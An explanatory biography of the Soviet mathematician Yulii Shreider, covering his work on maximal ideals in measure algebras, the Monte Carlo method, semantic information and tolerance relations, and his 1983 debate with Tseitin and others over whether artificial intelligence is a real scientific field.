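# Yulii Shreider (1927–1998): Soviet mathematician, information scientist and philosopher

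## Who was Yulii Shreider, and what mathematics did he begin with?

Yulii Anatolievich Shreider (1927–1998) was a Soviet mathematician, information scientist and philosopher. From 1961 to 1989 he worked at VINITI, the All-Union Institute of Scientific and Technical Information in Moscow, which collected and abstracted the world's scientific literature. He published more than 700 articles and books on subjects from pure mathematics to theology.

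Shreider was born in Dnepropetrovsk, in Soviet Ukraine. Math-Net.Ru's *Shreider Yulii Anatol'evich* gives his birth date as 28 October 1927. The Soviet state executed his father, an engineer, in 1937. Corley's *Obituary* (1998) reports that Shreider, as the son of an "enemy of the people", still managed to enter Moscow State University, and that he graduated in mathematics in 1946, aged eighteen. In 1950 he took his first research degree there under Israel Gelfand, whom Kirillov, in *Israel M. Gelfand* (2023), counts among the most influential mathematicians of the twentieth century.

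English sources often confuse Shreider's degrees because the Soviet system had two. He became a candidate of sciences in mathematics in 1950 and a doctor of sciences in philosophy in 1981. The candidate degree was roughly equivalent to a PhD, while the doctorate required a further thesis, usually defended many years later. In *Yuli (Julius) Schreider* (1999), Alexei Sharov, who wrote a book with him, translates the 1950 degree as a PhD and explains that the 1981 degree ranks higher. At least one English account says Shreider finished a doctorate in 1949 and a "postdoctoral" dissertation in 1950, three decades before he earned the higher degree.

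### The thesis on rings of measures

The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Yuli Anatoljevitch Shreider* lists his 1950 thesis as "Maximal ideals in rings of measures with convolution". The thesis belongs to functional analysis, which studies spaces whose points are functions or similar objects.

A measure is a distribution of mass. For example, a fair die gives a measure with mass 1/6 on each of the numbers 1 to 6. Mass can also be spread smoothly along an interval, and the theory allows negative and complex masses as long as the total amount is finite.

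Convolution makes one measure out of two by adding positions and multiplying masses. Two dice have 36 equally likely outcomes. Six of them (1 and 6, 2 and 5, and so on) add up to 7, so the convolution of the two dice has mass 6/36 at 7. It has only 1/36 at 2. Written out for whole numbers, the rule is

(μ ∗ ν)(s) = Σ μ(k) · ν(s − k), summed over all k,

and an integral replaces the sum when the mass is smooth.

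A ring is a collection of things that one can add, subtract and multiply under the usual rules. Measures form a ring with convolution as the multiplication. A unit mass at zero acts as the number 1, because convolving with it is like adding zero to a die roll, which changes nothing.

An ideal is a part of a ring that is closed under addition and contains the product of any of its elements with any element of the ring. In the ring of whole numbers, the multiples of 6 form an ideal, but it is not maximal because the even numbers form a larger ideal that contains it. The multiples of 7 form a maximal ideal because the only larger ideal that contains them is the whole ring.

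Dice again provide an example among measures. If we count the mass on even numbers as positive and the mass on odd numbers as negative, the signed sum for a fair die is zero. If we add a second die, loaded in any way, the total rolled is still even exactly half the time, so the signed sum is still zero. The measures whose signed sum is zero form a maximal ideal.

The Fourier transform is a family of such tests. The rule "plus for even, minus for odd" is a character, meaning a function χ of absolute value 1 with χ(x + y) = χ(x)χ(y). On a circle, the continuous characters are the waves e^(2πinx), one for each integer n. Weighting a measure by one of these waves and adding up the result gives the measure's transform at that frequency. Because a character turns sums into products, the transform of a convolution is the product of the two transforms. The measures whose transform is zero at a given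 frequency therefore form a maximal ideal.

In Gelfand's general theory, an element of such a ring has an inverse exactly when it lies in no maximal ideal, so a complete list of these ideals would show which convolutions can be undone. The characters give the complete list on the whole numbers, but not on the line or the circle. *A theorem on algebras of measures on topological groups* calls the ideals that come from continuous characters "fundamental" and notes that others exist in general. For example, adding up the isolated point masses of a measure on the circle, and ignoring the rest of the measure, respects both addition and convolution. The measures for which this sum is zero therefore form a maximal ideal, but no single frequency produces it. Some measures even have no inverse although their transform stays well away from zero at every frequency.

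Shreider described all the maximal ideals, including those the Fourier transform misses. Brown and Moran (1974), in *Bernoulli Measure Algebras*, credit his work with the description of them by "generalized characters". An ordinary character is one function that serves for every measure. A generalized character is a family of bounded functions, with a separate χ_μ for each measure μ, and in Brown and Moran's version it meets three conditions:

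- If μ has no mass wherever ν has none, then χ_μ and χ_ν agree on the mass of μ.
- χ_(μ∗ν)(x + y) = χ_μ(x) · χ_ν(y) for almost all x and y.
- The functions are not all zero.

Integrating χ_μ against μ gives a number h(μ), and the middle condition ensures that h(μ ∗ ν) = h(μ) · h(ν). The measures with h(μ) = 0 form a maximal ideal, and every maximal ideal arises this way. In the point-mass example, χ_μ is 1 at the point masses of μ and 0 elsewhere. Shreider worded the middle condition differently, and Brown and Moran remark that he took pains to keep the formal likeness to ordinary characters.

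In a further paper he built what they call "an unusual generalized character". Their own theorem, which they present as a generalization of that construction, concerns measures of the Cantor type. Infinitely many coin tosses determine which of a series of ever smaller steps are taken, and the measure is the distribution of the end point. If the ratios between successive steps are unbounded, there is a generalized character whose function on such a measure is the constant 1/2, whereas an ordinary character has absolute value 1 everywhere. On the convolution of the measure with itself, the constant must then be 1/4. Because the two constants differ, the measure and its convolution must sit on entirely separate sets, unlike the totals of one die and two dice, which overlap from 2 to 6.

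The description was complete but hard to use. Brown and Moran quote Joseph Taylor, whose *The structure of convolution measure algebras* (1965) belongs to the same line of research, as exclaiming that generalized characters "are clearly impossible to understand". Their point is that the general theorem helps little with any particular measure, and they respond by working out special cases. The theorem had reached Western readers early. The American Mathematical Society published a translation of Shreider's main paper in 1953, and Walter Rudin's survey *Measure algebras on abelian groups* cited it in 1959.

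V. B. Borschev, a colleague at VINITI, recalled Shreider as a prodigy who left school at fourteen and finished university in three years. According to Borschev, Shreider brought Gelfand a solution of the continuum problem while still a student, Gelfand found one small error, and the attempt later became the basis of the dissertation. The continuum problem asks whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of points on a line. The link to the dissertation is doubtful, because this is a problem in set theory, far from the thesis's subject of maximal ideals in rings of measures. Shreider was working on that subject within two years of graduating, since the journal received the manuscript of *The structure of maximal ideals in rings of measures with convolution* (1950) on 29 June 1948. The "small error" is doubtful too. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed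 that the usual axioms of set theory neither refute nor prove Cantor's conjecture that no such set exists, so correcting one small error could not have made a student's proof work. Shreider may well have taken some bold manuscript to Gelfand, but Borschev's memory is the only evidence connecting it with the thesis.

Borschev also recalled that an eminent professor had to insist before the university would admit Shreider to graduate study, and that it forced him out afterwards despite a brilliant dissertation. He blamed antisemitism for both. Corley writes that Shreider spent ten years in secret research institutes, but does not name them. The ten years fit the interval between his thesis and VINITI, not the fifteen years between his graduation and VINITI. Neither Borschev nor Corley explains how a man with Shreider's family record came to work in secret institutes. His publications thin out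 during this period. The MaRDI portal's *Yu. A. Shreider* lists five papers from 1948 to 1951 and then none until 1957, though it omits at least one paper on a new subject.

### The Monte Carlo method

That subject was the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by repeated random trials. Russian authors called it the method of statistical trials. In *A Primer for the Monte Carlo Method*, Sobol' (1994) dates the method to an American article of 1949 and says that Shreider, V. V. Chavchanidze and V. S. Vladimirov wrote the first Soviet papers on it, in 1955 and 1956. Statisticians had sampled at random by hand well before 1949, but this was so laborious that the method became practical only with computers.

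A standard example is estimating π. In a square with sides of length 1, a quarter circle of radius 1 centred on one corner covers π/4 of the area, or about 78.5 per cent. If points are scattered over the square at random, the share that lands inside the quarter circle, multiplied by 4, gives an estimate of π. If 7,850 of 10,000 points land inside, the estimate is 3.14.

The likely error follows from the arithmetic of yes-or-no trials. With p = π/4 and N points, the standard error is

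4 · √(p(1 − p)/N) ≈ 1.64/√N,

which comes to about 0.016 for 10,000 points and 0.0016 for 1,000,000. One more correct decimal place costs a hundred times as many points.

The method is inefficient for flat figures, and Sobol' writes that nobody uses it for plane areas in practice. It is more useful in many dimensions. A grid with ten divisions along each axis needs 100 points in a plane and ten billion in ten dimensions. The Monte Carlo error shrinks as 1/√N in both cases, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Monte-Carlo method*.

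Shreider edited and co-wrote an early Soviet handbook on the subject. Its introduction, reproduced in Mir Titles' *Method of Statistical Testing* (2021), describes the method as closer in spirit to physical experiment than to classical computation. The user cannot reliably work out the error in advance and has to estimate it from the spread of the results, as in a laboratory. But a single mistake by the computer does little harm. When π is estimated from 10,000 points, misjudging one of them changes the estimate by 0.0004.

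Its seven chapters cover principles, integrals, neutron physics, queues, detecting signals in noise, and producing random numbers. In the neutron problem, a program follows one neutron at a time through a plate of material. It randomly draws the distance to the next collision, whether the nucleus absorbs or scatters the neutron, and the new direction if the neutron scatters. The share of simulated neutrons that come out on the far side is an estimate of the probability that a neutron passes through the plate.

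Another section treats problems that involve no chance. Suppose someone holds the edge of a metal plate at known temperatures and wants the steady temperature at one inner point. On a fine grid, the temperature at each inner point is the average of the temperatures at its four neighbours. So one can start at the chosen point, step randomly between neighbours until reaching the edge, and record the temperature there. The average over many walks approaches the answer, and there is no need to compute temperatures for the rest of the plate.

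Generating the random numbers was difficult. In a common method described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the machine multiplies the previous number by a fixed power of 5, keeps the last m binary digits and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. This process is deterministic, and the sequence repeats after 2^(m−2) steps. The handbook compares such methods with physical noise sources and gives tests for both.

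It also has a section on reducing the spread of the results, which turned out to matter more than early users expected. Granovskii and Ermakov recall in their survey *Metod Monte-Karlo* that after the first successes with computers, people in the Soviet Union and abroad were wrongly confident that faster machines would let the method solve practically any problem without further theory. Interest fell when this proved wrong, and revived with theoretical work.

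In 1961 the Moscow publisher Fizmatgiz published Buslenko and Shreider's *Metod statističeskich ispytanij (Monte-Karlo)*, on carrying out the Monte Carlo method on digital computers. The larger collective volume followed in Moscow in 1962. Elsevier published an English translation, *Method of statistical testing*, in 1964, with Shreider as editor. Pergamon published another, *The Monte Carlo Method*, in 1966 and reprinted it in 1967, according to a French library's catalogue entry. The Pergamon version contains sections that are missing from the Elsevier contents list, including one on special-purpose Monte Carlo machines.

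The Los Alamos bibliography lists five authors for it: N. P. Buslenko, D. I. Golenko, Shreider, I. M. Sobol' and V. G. Sragovich (Buslenko, Golenko and colleagues, 1966). None of the catalogue records assigns chapters to authors, so Shreider's contribution beyond the editing is unknown.

By the time the collective volume appeared, Shreider had moved to VINITI, but he kept a tie to Moscow State University. He advised Boris Polyak, later a leading figure in the mathematics of optimization, who took his degree there in 1963. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Polyak as Shreider's only student, so the 73 academic descendants it counts for Shreider are Polyak and Polyak's own descendants.

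## What did he work on at the Soviet institute for scientific information?

The Academy of Sciences founded the institute in 1952, and it took the name VINITI in a 1955 reorganization. VINITI published its abstracts in a series of periodicals called the *Referativny Zhurnal* (Abstract Journal). According to *Scientific and Technical Information as One of the Problems of Cybernetics* (Vleduts, Nalimov and Styazhkin, 1959), the institute covered 11,000 to 12,000 journals and used 12,000 freelance abstractors at the end of the 1950s.

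The number of scientific publications was doubling every 10 to 15 years, faster than this system could grow. At that rate, VINITI would have needed about a thousand times as many abstractors within 100 to 150 years, or about 12 million. An American survey found that research chemists already spent a third of their working time searching for, reading and exchanging scientific information. Vleduts and colleagues concluded that machines would have to do part of the work.

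They described one early method of automatic abstracting. A computer discards common words such as prepositions, counts the rest and marks the most frequent ones as significant. In each phrase it finds the stretch that contains the significant words, squares their number and divides by the length of the stretch. Four significant words in a stretch of eight give a score of 16/8 = 2. The computer then joins the highest-scoring phrases to form the abstract. The first experiments went well, but the procedure ignores what the words mean. A search that only matches words has the same weakness, so a request for articles about "cars" misses an article about "automobiles".

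Shreider spent most of his career in VINITI's department of semiotics, the study of signs and their meanings. The linguist E. V. Rakhilina (2016), in her memoir *Istorii nauki*, calls the department the only wholly scientific unit in an institute that otherwise produced abstracts, reviews and reports. In the 1980s, when she worked there, its linguists and mathematicians shared two small adjoining rooms and pursued their own research. She remembers Shreider coming in with graduate students or with Mikhail Arapov, his regular co-author. Before publishing anything, the staff needed a signed form certifying that the work contained nothing new. Shreider also lectured to mathematicians and linguists at Moscow State University, according to *Yuli (Julius) Schreider*.

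### Information as a change in the reader

In "On the semantic characteristics of information" (1965), Shreider proposed a measure of information that depends on who receives it. The fullest English summary is by Braga, in *Semantic Theories of Information* (1977).

Shreider called the receiver's stock of knowledge a thesaurus and wrote it θ. In ordinary use a thesaurus is a dictionary that groups words by meaning. In his model it is a set of concepts and the links between them. A text T acts on the thesaurus and may change it. The rest of the model follows from a few definitions:

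- Each text T has an operator A_T, a rule that turns the thesaurus before reading into the thesaurus after reading.
- The amount of information I(θ, T) is the degree to which T changes θ.
- If T leaves θ as it was, I(θ, T) = 0.
- Two texts are synonymous if they have the same operator.

Two texts can therefore carry equal amounts of information without being synonymous. A timetable and a recipe, for example, might change a reader's knowledge of different subjects by the same amount.

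The amount of information also depends on how the reader interprets texts. Two people may know the same facts, but only one may be able to follow a legal contract. Shreider therefore distinguished a narrow thesaurus, which holds only the knowledge, from a wide one, which also holds the rules for constructing A_T. The text and the wide thesaurus together determine the amount. With a narrow thesaurus, one must also specify the rules.

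The amount of information a reader gains from a text first rises and then falls as the reader's thesaurus, or prior knowledge, grows. Readers gain nothing if their thesaurus is too primitive for them to understand the text, or so saturated that they already know everything in it.

Suppose a page about vaccines makes 20 statements, each linking two concepts. We count the links a reader gains from the page. She gains a link only if she already knows both concepts but doesn't yet know that they are linked.

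| Reader | Statements whose concepts she knows | Links she knew already | Links gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Student | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Specialist | 20 | 19 | 1 |

The child and the specialist gain equally little, because the child lacks the concepts for 17 of the 20 statements and the specialist already knows 19 of the links.

Shreider also gave the thesaurus a formal structure. It consists of a set P of predicates (properties such as "new" or "is a house") with the relations between them, a set M of objects, and a set C of events. Formal expressions state facts about a single object, about all the objects now in M, or about all objects that may ever enter it. An expression of the last kind, such as "everything with property b has property a", amounts to a link between the properties, in which b implies a.

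His own example was the sentence "Today a new house was built". The reader's set P must already contain four predicates: "house", "new", "to be built" and "today". Analysing the sentence then fills the sets M and C, with the house as an object and its construction as an event. If the reader cannot find such a formal expression in a text, the text cannot change the reader's thesaurus. Shreider concluded that two parties can understand each other only if their thesauruses are similarly complex. Braga saw this requirement as a challenge for communication between people and machines.

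### Rival measures

Claude Shannon's measure of information, published in 1948, depends on how improbable a message is. A message of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so one of eight equally likely messages carries 3 bits. A page about vaccines sent over a given channel carries the same number of bits whether a child or a specialist reads it. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory, which concerned the transmission of signals.

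Shreider's model covers the situation Shannon described as a special case. Suppose a thesaurus is nothing more than a list of possible events with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. A message changes the probabilities, and one can measure the change by the fall in entropy, the quantity

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If a traveller thinks her train is equally likely to leave from any of four platforms, her uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 2 bits. A reliable announcement of the platform reduces it to zero, so she gains 2 bits of information. Shreider objected that this measure requires a probability for every event before the message arrives, and that in some cases nobody can supply one. He also thought that in some situations, such as machine translation, the receiver's ability to understand mattered more than probabilities.

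Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel did try to measure meaning. Their theory of 1952 uses an artificial language with a fixed list of objects and properties, and it measures a statement by the possibilities it rules out. Tondl (1972), in *K problemam semanticheskoi informatsii*, traces the idea to Karl Popper's work in the 1930s and gives the two measures, where p is the probability of a statement i:

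cont(i) = 1 − p(i) and inf(i) = −log₂ p(i).

Two lamps that can each be on or off have four possible states. If these are equally probable, "lamp A is on" rules out two of them, so its cont is 1/2 and its inf is 1 bit. "Both lamps are on" rules out three, so its cont is 3/4 and its inf is 2 bits. The inf values of independent statements add up (1 + 1 = 2), but their cont values do not, since 1/2 + 1/2 is more than 3/4.

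"Lamp A is on or off" rules out nothing and scores zero on both measures. A contradiction rules out all four states, so its cont is 1, the highest possible value. Zerkal (2014), in *Semanticheskaya informatsiya i podkhody k ee otsenke*, reports that the philosopher Luciano Floridi later named this result the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. To resolve it, Tondl applied the measure only to true statements.

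Carnap and Bar-Hillel could also take prior knowledge into account. If someone already knows i, the content that j adds is cont(i and j) − cont(i). This is zero when j follows from i, and never larger than cont(j). Prior knowledge can therefore reduce the content a statement adds but cannot increase it. In Shreider's model it can do both, because a reader may need some knowledge before she can understand the text. Carnap and Bar-Hillel did not need to consider this because their measure applies to statements in a language, and Bar-Hillel held that semantic information had nothing to do with communication.

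Shreider's model also differs from Carnap and Bar-Hillel's in how it treats mathematics. On their measures, a theorem that follows from logic alone has no content because it is true in every possible state, yet a student can learn a great deal from its proof. Jaakko Hintikka dealt with this in 1970 by adding a measure called surface information, which depends on how deeply someone has analysed a statement. Shreider's model needs no such addition, because a proof that gives the student a new link changes her thesaurus.

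### How large is a change in knowledge?

The model's main weakness is that "degree of change" has no obvious unit. In the vaccine page example, we counted links gained. But suppose that, because of her one new link, the specialist decides that 30 of her old links are wrong and drops them. If we count every link added or removed, she has undergone 31 changes and the student only 12. Which reader changed more depends on how we count, and the general definition doesn't specify that.

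Braga thought the theory accomplished little. She objected that it did not describe the initial state of the thesaurus and that it imposed too many rules. It also relied on an analysis of texts that machines could not yet perform. Shreider conceded part of this, calling the theory only a crude model of comprehension. He treated building an algorithm to analyse texts as a problem closely connected with machine translation.

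Another of her objections is weaker. She argued that a message keeps its meaning when repeated, so a text that changes nothing should not count as empty. But I(θ, T) measures what a particular reader gains from a text, so a value of zero does not make the text meaningless. The repeated message still has its operator, which may change another reader's thesaurus.

Braga proposed measuring relevance instead, as a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much an observer has in common with a set of events. This avoids Shreider's formal apparatus, but a measure of overlap alone would give the specialist the highest score for a page from which she learns almost nothing.

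Later researchers returned to the same problem. Lezhava, Kamkamidze and Verikishvili (2005), in *To the problem of semantical information theory development*, defined a measure for an automatic inference system as the receiver. The change is easier to measure in such a system because its designers know what it contains, but this gives no unit for human knowledge. Mark Burgin defined information for a system as anything that changes its store of knowledge, images and ideas, which is close to Shreider's definition, but according to Zerkal he returned to probability to measure it. Maksimov and Lebedev (2022), in *Ob odnom podkhode k opredeleniyu semanticheskoi informatsii*, still locate semantic information in the interaction between a text and a target that receives it.

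Shreider took part in a Soviet discussion of concepts of information that few Western specialists would have known. Belkin (1975), in *Some soviet concepts of information for information science*, found much more work on the subject in the Soviet Union than in English-speaking countries, and wrote that most of it was unknown to information scientists outside the socialist world.

### Resemblance and order

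Shreider wrote books on two general mathematical questions that arise in studying thesauruses and texts. *What Is Distance?* deals with how far apart things are, as in measuring how much a thesaurus has changed. *Equality, Resemblance, and Order* deals with treating different things as equal for some purpose, as in calling two texts synonymous. The usual dates for the books, 1974 and 1975, belong to the English editions, and the Russian originals are older. The MaRDI portal also lists his 1970 paper "Tolerance spaces."

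The three nouns in the second book's title correspond to three kinds of relation. They differ in whether a thing is related to itself, whether the relation is mutual, and whether the first thing must be related to the third when the first is related to the second and the second to the third. The words "cat", "cot" and "dot" illustrate them.

| Relation | Is each thing related to itself? | Is it mutual? | Does it carry over? | Example |
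|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Begins with the same letter |
| Tolerance | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | At most one letter apart |
| Strict order | No | Never | Yes | Comes earlier in the alphabet |

An equivalence sorts things into groups that don't overlap. For example, "begins with the same letter" puts "cat" and "cot" in one group and "dot" in another. Shreider's synonymy is also an equivalence. If one text has the same operator as a second, and the second has the same operator as a third, so do the first and third.

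Tolerance is a model of resemblance. Cat resembles cot and cot resembles dot, because each pair differs by one letter. But cat and dot differ by two letters, so they do not resemble each other. The groups {cat, cot} and {cot, dot} overlap at cot. If resemblance always carried over from one pair to the next, cat and dot would have to be in the same group. So would dog, which is one letter away from dot but has no letters in common with cat.

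Any tolerance relation can also be described as sharing at least one feature. Cat and cot share the pattern "c, any letter, t", and cot and dot share "any letter, o, t", but cat and dot share no such pattern. Similarly, if a library treats two articles as related when they share a keyword, an article on vaccines and statistics is related to one on vaccines and to one on statistics, but those two need not be related to each other.

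Shreider was also interested in majority decisions. When people classify an object by many characteristics, they go by what most of the characteristics indicate, much as an election goes by what most voters want. *Yuli (Julius) Schreider* reports that this comparison led him to study voting systems and develop a theory of "majority structures". Two objects that each share most characteristics with a third need not share most characteristics with each other. For example, "cat" and "dot" each match "cot" in two of three letters, but match each other only in the last.

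Order is different because it has a direction. In alphabetical order, "cat" comes before "cot" and "cot" before "dot", so "cat" comes before "dot". Alphabetical order ranks every pair of different words, but other orders leave some pairs unranked. A specialist's thesaurus may contain everything in a student's and more. If a chemist and a historian each know things the other does not, neither's thesaurus contains the other's.

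### Distance

Mathematicians call a function d a distance if it satisfies three axioms for all x, y and z:

1. d(x, y) is never negative, and it is zero only when x and y are the same.
2. d(x, y) = d(y, x).
3. d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

The third axiom is the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through y cannot be shorter than the direct route. The number of positions in which two words of equal length differ is a distance. It is 1 between cat and cot, 1 between cot and dot, and 2 between cat and dot, which does not exceed 1 + 1. Driving distance in a town with one-way streets can break the second axiom, because the way back may be longer.

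Any distance gives a tolerance relation if one chooses a limit and says that two things resemble each other when the distance between them is no greater than that limit. Each thing then resembles itself by the first axiom, and resemblance is mutual by the second. But if A resembles B and B resembles C, A need not resemble C, because two distances within the limit can add up to more than the limit. For the three words, a limit of 1 gives the relation "at most one letter apart", and a limit of 2 makes all three resemble one another.

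More than one measure of distance satisfies the three axioms. For example, a point 3 kilometres east and 4 kilometres north of another is 5 kilometres away in a straight line and 7 along a grid of streets. Thesauruses, treated as sets of links, also allow more than one distance. One is the number of links that appear in only one of the two thesauruses. Another is the total weight of those links, where each link has a fixed positive weight and an important one might count ten times as much as a trivial one. We can therefore use geometry to define "degree of change" precisely, but someone still has to decide how much each link should count.

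### The two later books

*Systems and Models*, which Shreider wrote with Alexei Sharov and published in Russian in 1982, deals with another way things can belong together. In *On Systems and Models*, Sharov contrasts systems with sets. A set starts from elements, which may be unrelated, as in his example of a star, an apple and freedom. A system starts from a whole, which one then divides into components that are either similar or interconnected. A bicycle's two wheels are similar, whereas its pedals and chain are connected without being alike. A tolerance relation on shape would capture the similarity of the wheels but miss the connection between the pedals and the chain. According to Sharov, individual components also emerge through interaction, whereas a set takes its elements as given.

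*Semantics and Categorization* appeared in Russian in 1991, and *Yuli (Julius) Schreider* lists it under the names of R. M. Frumkina and Shreider. At the Institute of Linguistics in Moscow, Frumkina led research in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Shreider saw a close parallel between describing a new group in biological classification and forming a new concept in a language, since both start from similarities between objects. The book's title points to the linguistic side of that parallel. The problem that tolerance relations describe arises with everyday words. For example, a stool resembles both a chair and a small table, and a speaker has to decide which word to extend to it or whether to use a new one.

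## What did he think of artificial intelligence?

Shreider set out his views on artificial intelligence (AI) in an exchange of letters that Tartu University, in Soviet Estonia, printed in 1983. The linguist I. P. Sevbo had sent sixteen questions to N. N. Leontyeva, S. Ya. Fitialov, G. S. Tseitin and Shreider, all of whom had worked on mathematical linguistics and machine translation since those fields' early days. *From Structural Linguistics to Artificial Intelligence* (Sevbo, Leontyeva and colleagues, 1983) contains their answers, a longer commentary by Shreider and Tseitin's reply to it.

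The Soviet Academy of Sciences had an AI research programme in the 1970s and 1980s. Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* places it within a wider movement to rationalize Soviet government and traces its assumptions to 1950s debates about cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

### A movement without a subject

Sevbo asked whether AI was a scientific discipline. Shreider answered that it was not, because it had neither a subject nor a method of its own. He called it a movement within science, whose members believed that human consciousness works like a machine, that computers can therefore perform truly intellectual tasks, and that working on this is good and pleasant.

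Shreider added that AI was "cybernetics today", only more pragmatic and without "the noble idealist Lyapunov". He was paraphrasing the French writer Henri Barbusse, who had written in the 1930s that Stalin was the Lenin of today. Alexei Lyapunov was a mathematician who had championed cybernetics in the Soviet Union.

Shreider proposed calling artificial intelligence "prosthetics of the intellect" instead. He did not explain the name, but it suggests that such systems help a person think without thinking on their own, much as an artificial leg helps a person walk but cannot walk by itself.

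In their preface to the Tartu volume, the editors asked whether AI was an independent field or, like cybernetics, a particular way of looking at problems from linguistics, psychology, logic and engineering. They wrote that the contributors considered it a definite part of science. Shreider, one of the contributors, said in the same volume that it was not.

Others had similar doubts. In *Dinamika issledovatel'skikh programm v oblasti iskusstvennogo intellekta*, Gerovitch (1991) quotes a 1975 remark by Earl Hunt, who wrote an early AI textbook, that AI researchers would not agree on a definition of their field as readily as physicists or chemists would. But Gerovitch does not conclude that AI lacked a subject. He describes five competing research programmes, each of which took a model of thinking from another field, such as logic or psychology, and turned it into computer programs. The programmes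 borrowed their models but worked on a common range of problems, so his account supports Shreider's complaint about method better than his complaint about subject. Among the few articles on the history of AI, Gerovitch also lists a 48-page survey by Shreider that VINITI published in 1990, so Shreider evidently went on studying the field despite his doubts about its status.

Tseitin objected to the word "movement" and said that he and his colleagues were simply doing a job. He conceded that there had been something like a movement in the late 1950s, after Soviet philosophers and journalists first denounced cybernetics and then made it fashionable. Popular pamphlets claimed that a machine could solve differential equations numerically but could never, in principle, find the general solution. Machine translation was then another refutation of such invented limits. Tseitin thought that by 1983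 the romantic period was over and that its grand ideas, such as a universal problem solver, had proved unproductive for concrete tasks in linguistics and AI. He did share Shreider's dislike of the name, which he thought sounded too much like advertising.

### Chess and patterns

When Sevbo asked how to tell an intelligent system from a primitive one, Shreider cited chess programs, because they could find nontrivial similarities and distinctions. He tentatively defined intelligence as a capacity for analogies that are not stupid, meaning the ability both to follow a pattern and to overcome it. A chess beginner, for example, learns not to give up a queen for a rook. A strong player usually follows this rule but breaks it when losing the queen leads to checkmate. A machine would need a rich stock of patterns and a complex system for switching between them.

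Shreider said he was only describing his intuition, but his example is awkward for his criticism of AI. If chess programs are intelligent, then computers already perform some truly intellectual tasks, as the movement believed. He could still deny that human consciousness works like a machine, but he would have to accept that intelligence, as he defined it, does not require a human mind.

Fitialov preferred Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. He saw no possible alternative, because it is people who judge how intelligent something is. Tseitin thought intelligent systems differed from others only in degree, and that looking for a boundary did harm. He noted that people complained about the "stupid" decisions of the ordinary operating system on Soviet mainframes, so they already expected intelligence from it. He feared that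 researchers would miss real AI while they dreamed of a romantic one.

Shreider was blunter about fuzzy sets, a mathematical tool then popular in AI. Fuzzy sets have degrees of membership, so a man might belong to the set of tall people to degree 0.7. Shreider said that such sets only hid difficulties behind cumbersome apparatus. His own tolerance relations also deal with vague resemblance, but in them any two things either resemble each other or don't. Tseitin agreed that researchers overrated fuzzy sets, though he thought they captured a real feature of some words.

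When Shreider was asked what ingredients a "strong" model of AI would need, he said he did not know, but that they were probably in short supply. He used the everyday Soviet word for goods missing from the shops.

### Could AI be impossible?

In his commentary, Shreider wrote that everyone in the exchange was talking about the same field, best called cognitology, a science of knowledge and understanding. Sevbo and Tseitin had already mentioned the term. Shreider thought the name affected what would count as a result. He argued that AI without success was nonsense, whereas cognitology could succeed by proving that AI was impossible. He would have considered such a proof a first-rate result, because "science should not depend on success".

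Tseitin said it was not serious to expect this. He defined AI as the transfer of human intellectual functions to machines, which he said was already happening on a modest scale and would soon go further. The term might also mean a device that was a person's intellectual equal, or one that housed a particular person's personality. He thought either would take an incredible amount of work, and he did not see who needed it or why.

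Shreider and Tseitin meant different things by AI. By Tseitin's definition, AI cannot be proved impossible, because machines already do some of the work. Shreider meant a genuine intellect in a machine, and proving that impossible would first require an exact definition of it. Mathematicians do have impossibility proofs, such as the theorem, which grew out of Turing's work, that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. But that theorem relies on exact definitions of a program and of stopping, and Shreider had only an intuition about intelligence. Part of the disagreement was about words, since the machines Tseitin described would also fit the name "prosthetics of the intellect" rather well.

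Shreider and Tseitin agreed that AI would not appear suddenly. Tseitin expected it to come through modest working systems, such as menus for questioning a database. Shreider added that people get used to what is happening around them, and would one day discover that the AI they had dreamed of had long existed in a very different form. He also suggested that AI researchers might be growing more stupid and lowering their demands. Tseitin answered that people grow more stupid whether or not they work on AI, and that the demands were changing as researchers learned what was realistic.

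Shreider regretted what the field had lost as one generation replaced another. The older researchers had wanted to describe language, while the newer ones wanted a working model and no longer asked what it was a model of. Some of the older group wrote poetry and knew the traditions of literary scholarship. They had often tried to overcome this background, he wrote, but at least they had something to overcome. He hoped that cognitology would revive some of it, though he wondered who in his generation could produce an example of concrete work.

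Tseitin thought the original aim had not been lost, because a good working model and an adequate description of the language each require the other. He was more worried about grand general ideas, and offered his own failure as a warning. He had once designed a program to recognize any situation from a text or a picture. Every word or detail would start its own process, and these processes would split, merge and compete. A "matchmaker" would look for similar fragments and suggest that they were the same thing, while a dispatcher would keep only the most successful processes running. Tseitin gave up when he got lost in the relations between the matchmaker and the data from the competing processes. He concluded that he had been looking for ideas that would suit every case when he should have been solving particular problems.

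### Meaning and cultural norms

Shreider criticized AI's treatment of language as well as its ambitions. Fitialov praised structuralism, which studies language as a system of formal relations, for turning linguistics into a natural science. Shreider called this a misfortune. He argued that linguists kept treating words as physical objects and so described meanings that did not exist. He thought there were instead traditions and norms for using words, which preserved the memory of a culture.

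Describing these norms also changes them. A dictionary entry can become an authority that speakers follow, whereas an astronomer's description of Mars has no effect on the planet.

He still accepted one structuralist principle, that linguists should study meaning without relying on their own knowledge of it. He explained this with two sentences about a piece of chalk:

- "I know that he knows that the chalk is white."
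- "I know that he knows what colour the chalk is."

Anyone who says the first sentence must also know the colour of the chalk, but someone who says the second need not. In modern logic, K_a(p) means that a knows that p. If p is "the chalk is white", the first sentence has the form K_I(K_he(p)), which implies K_I(p) because nobody can know something false. If white and not white are the only possible answers, the second is K_I(K_he(p) or K_he(not p)), which does not imply K_I(p). Shreider compared the first speaker to an examiner, who already has the answers, and the second to a researcher who studies another person's knowledge. He wanted linguists to be like the researcher.

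Tseitin replied that he did not know who was treating words as physical objects, and that he did not see why scientific methods should be incompatible with a cultural subject. He pointed out that people still treat the heart as a symbol of feeling, although surgeons have learned to operate on it. Scientists set some aspects of a subject aside and return to them later. Linguists had done this with meaning, and he thought they now understood it better than if they had spent those years pondering "the meaning of meaning".

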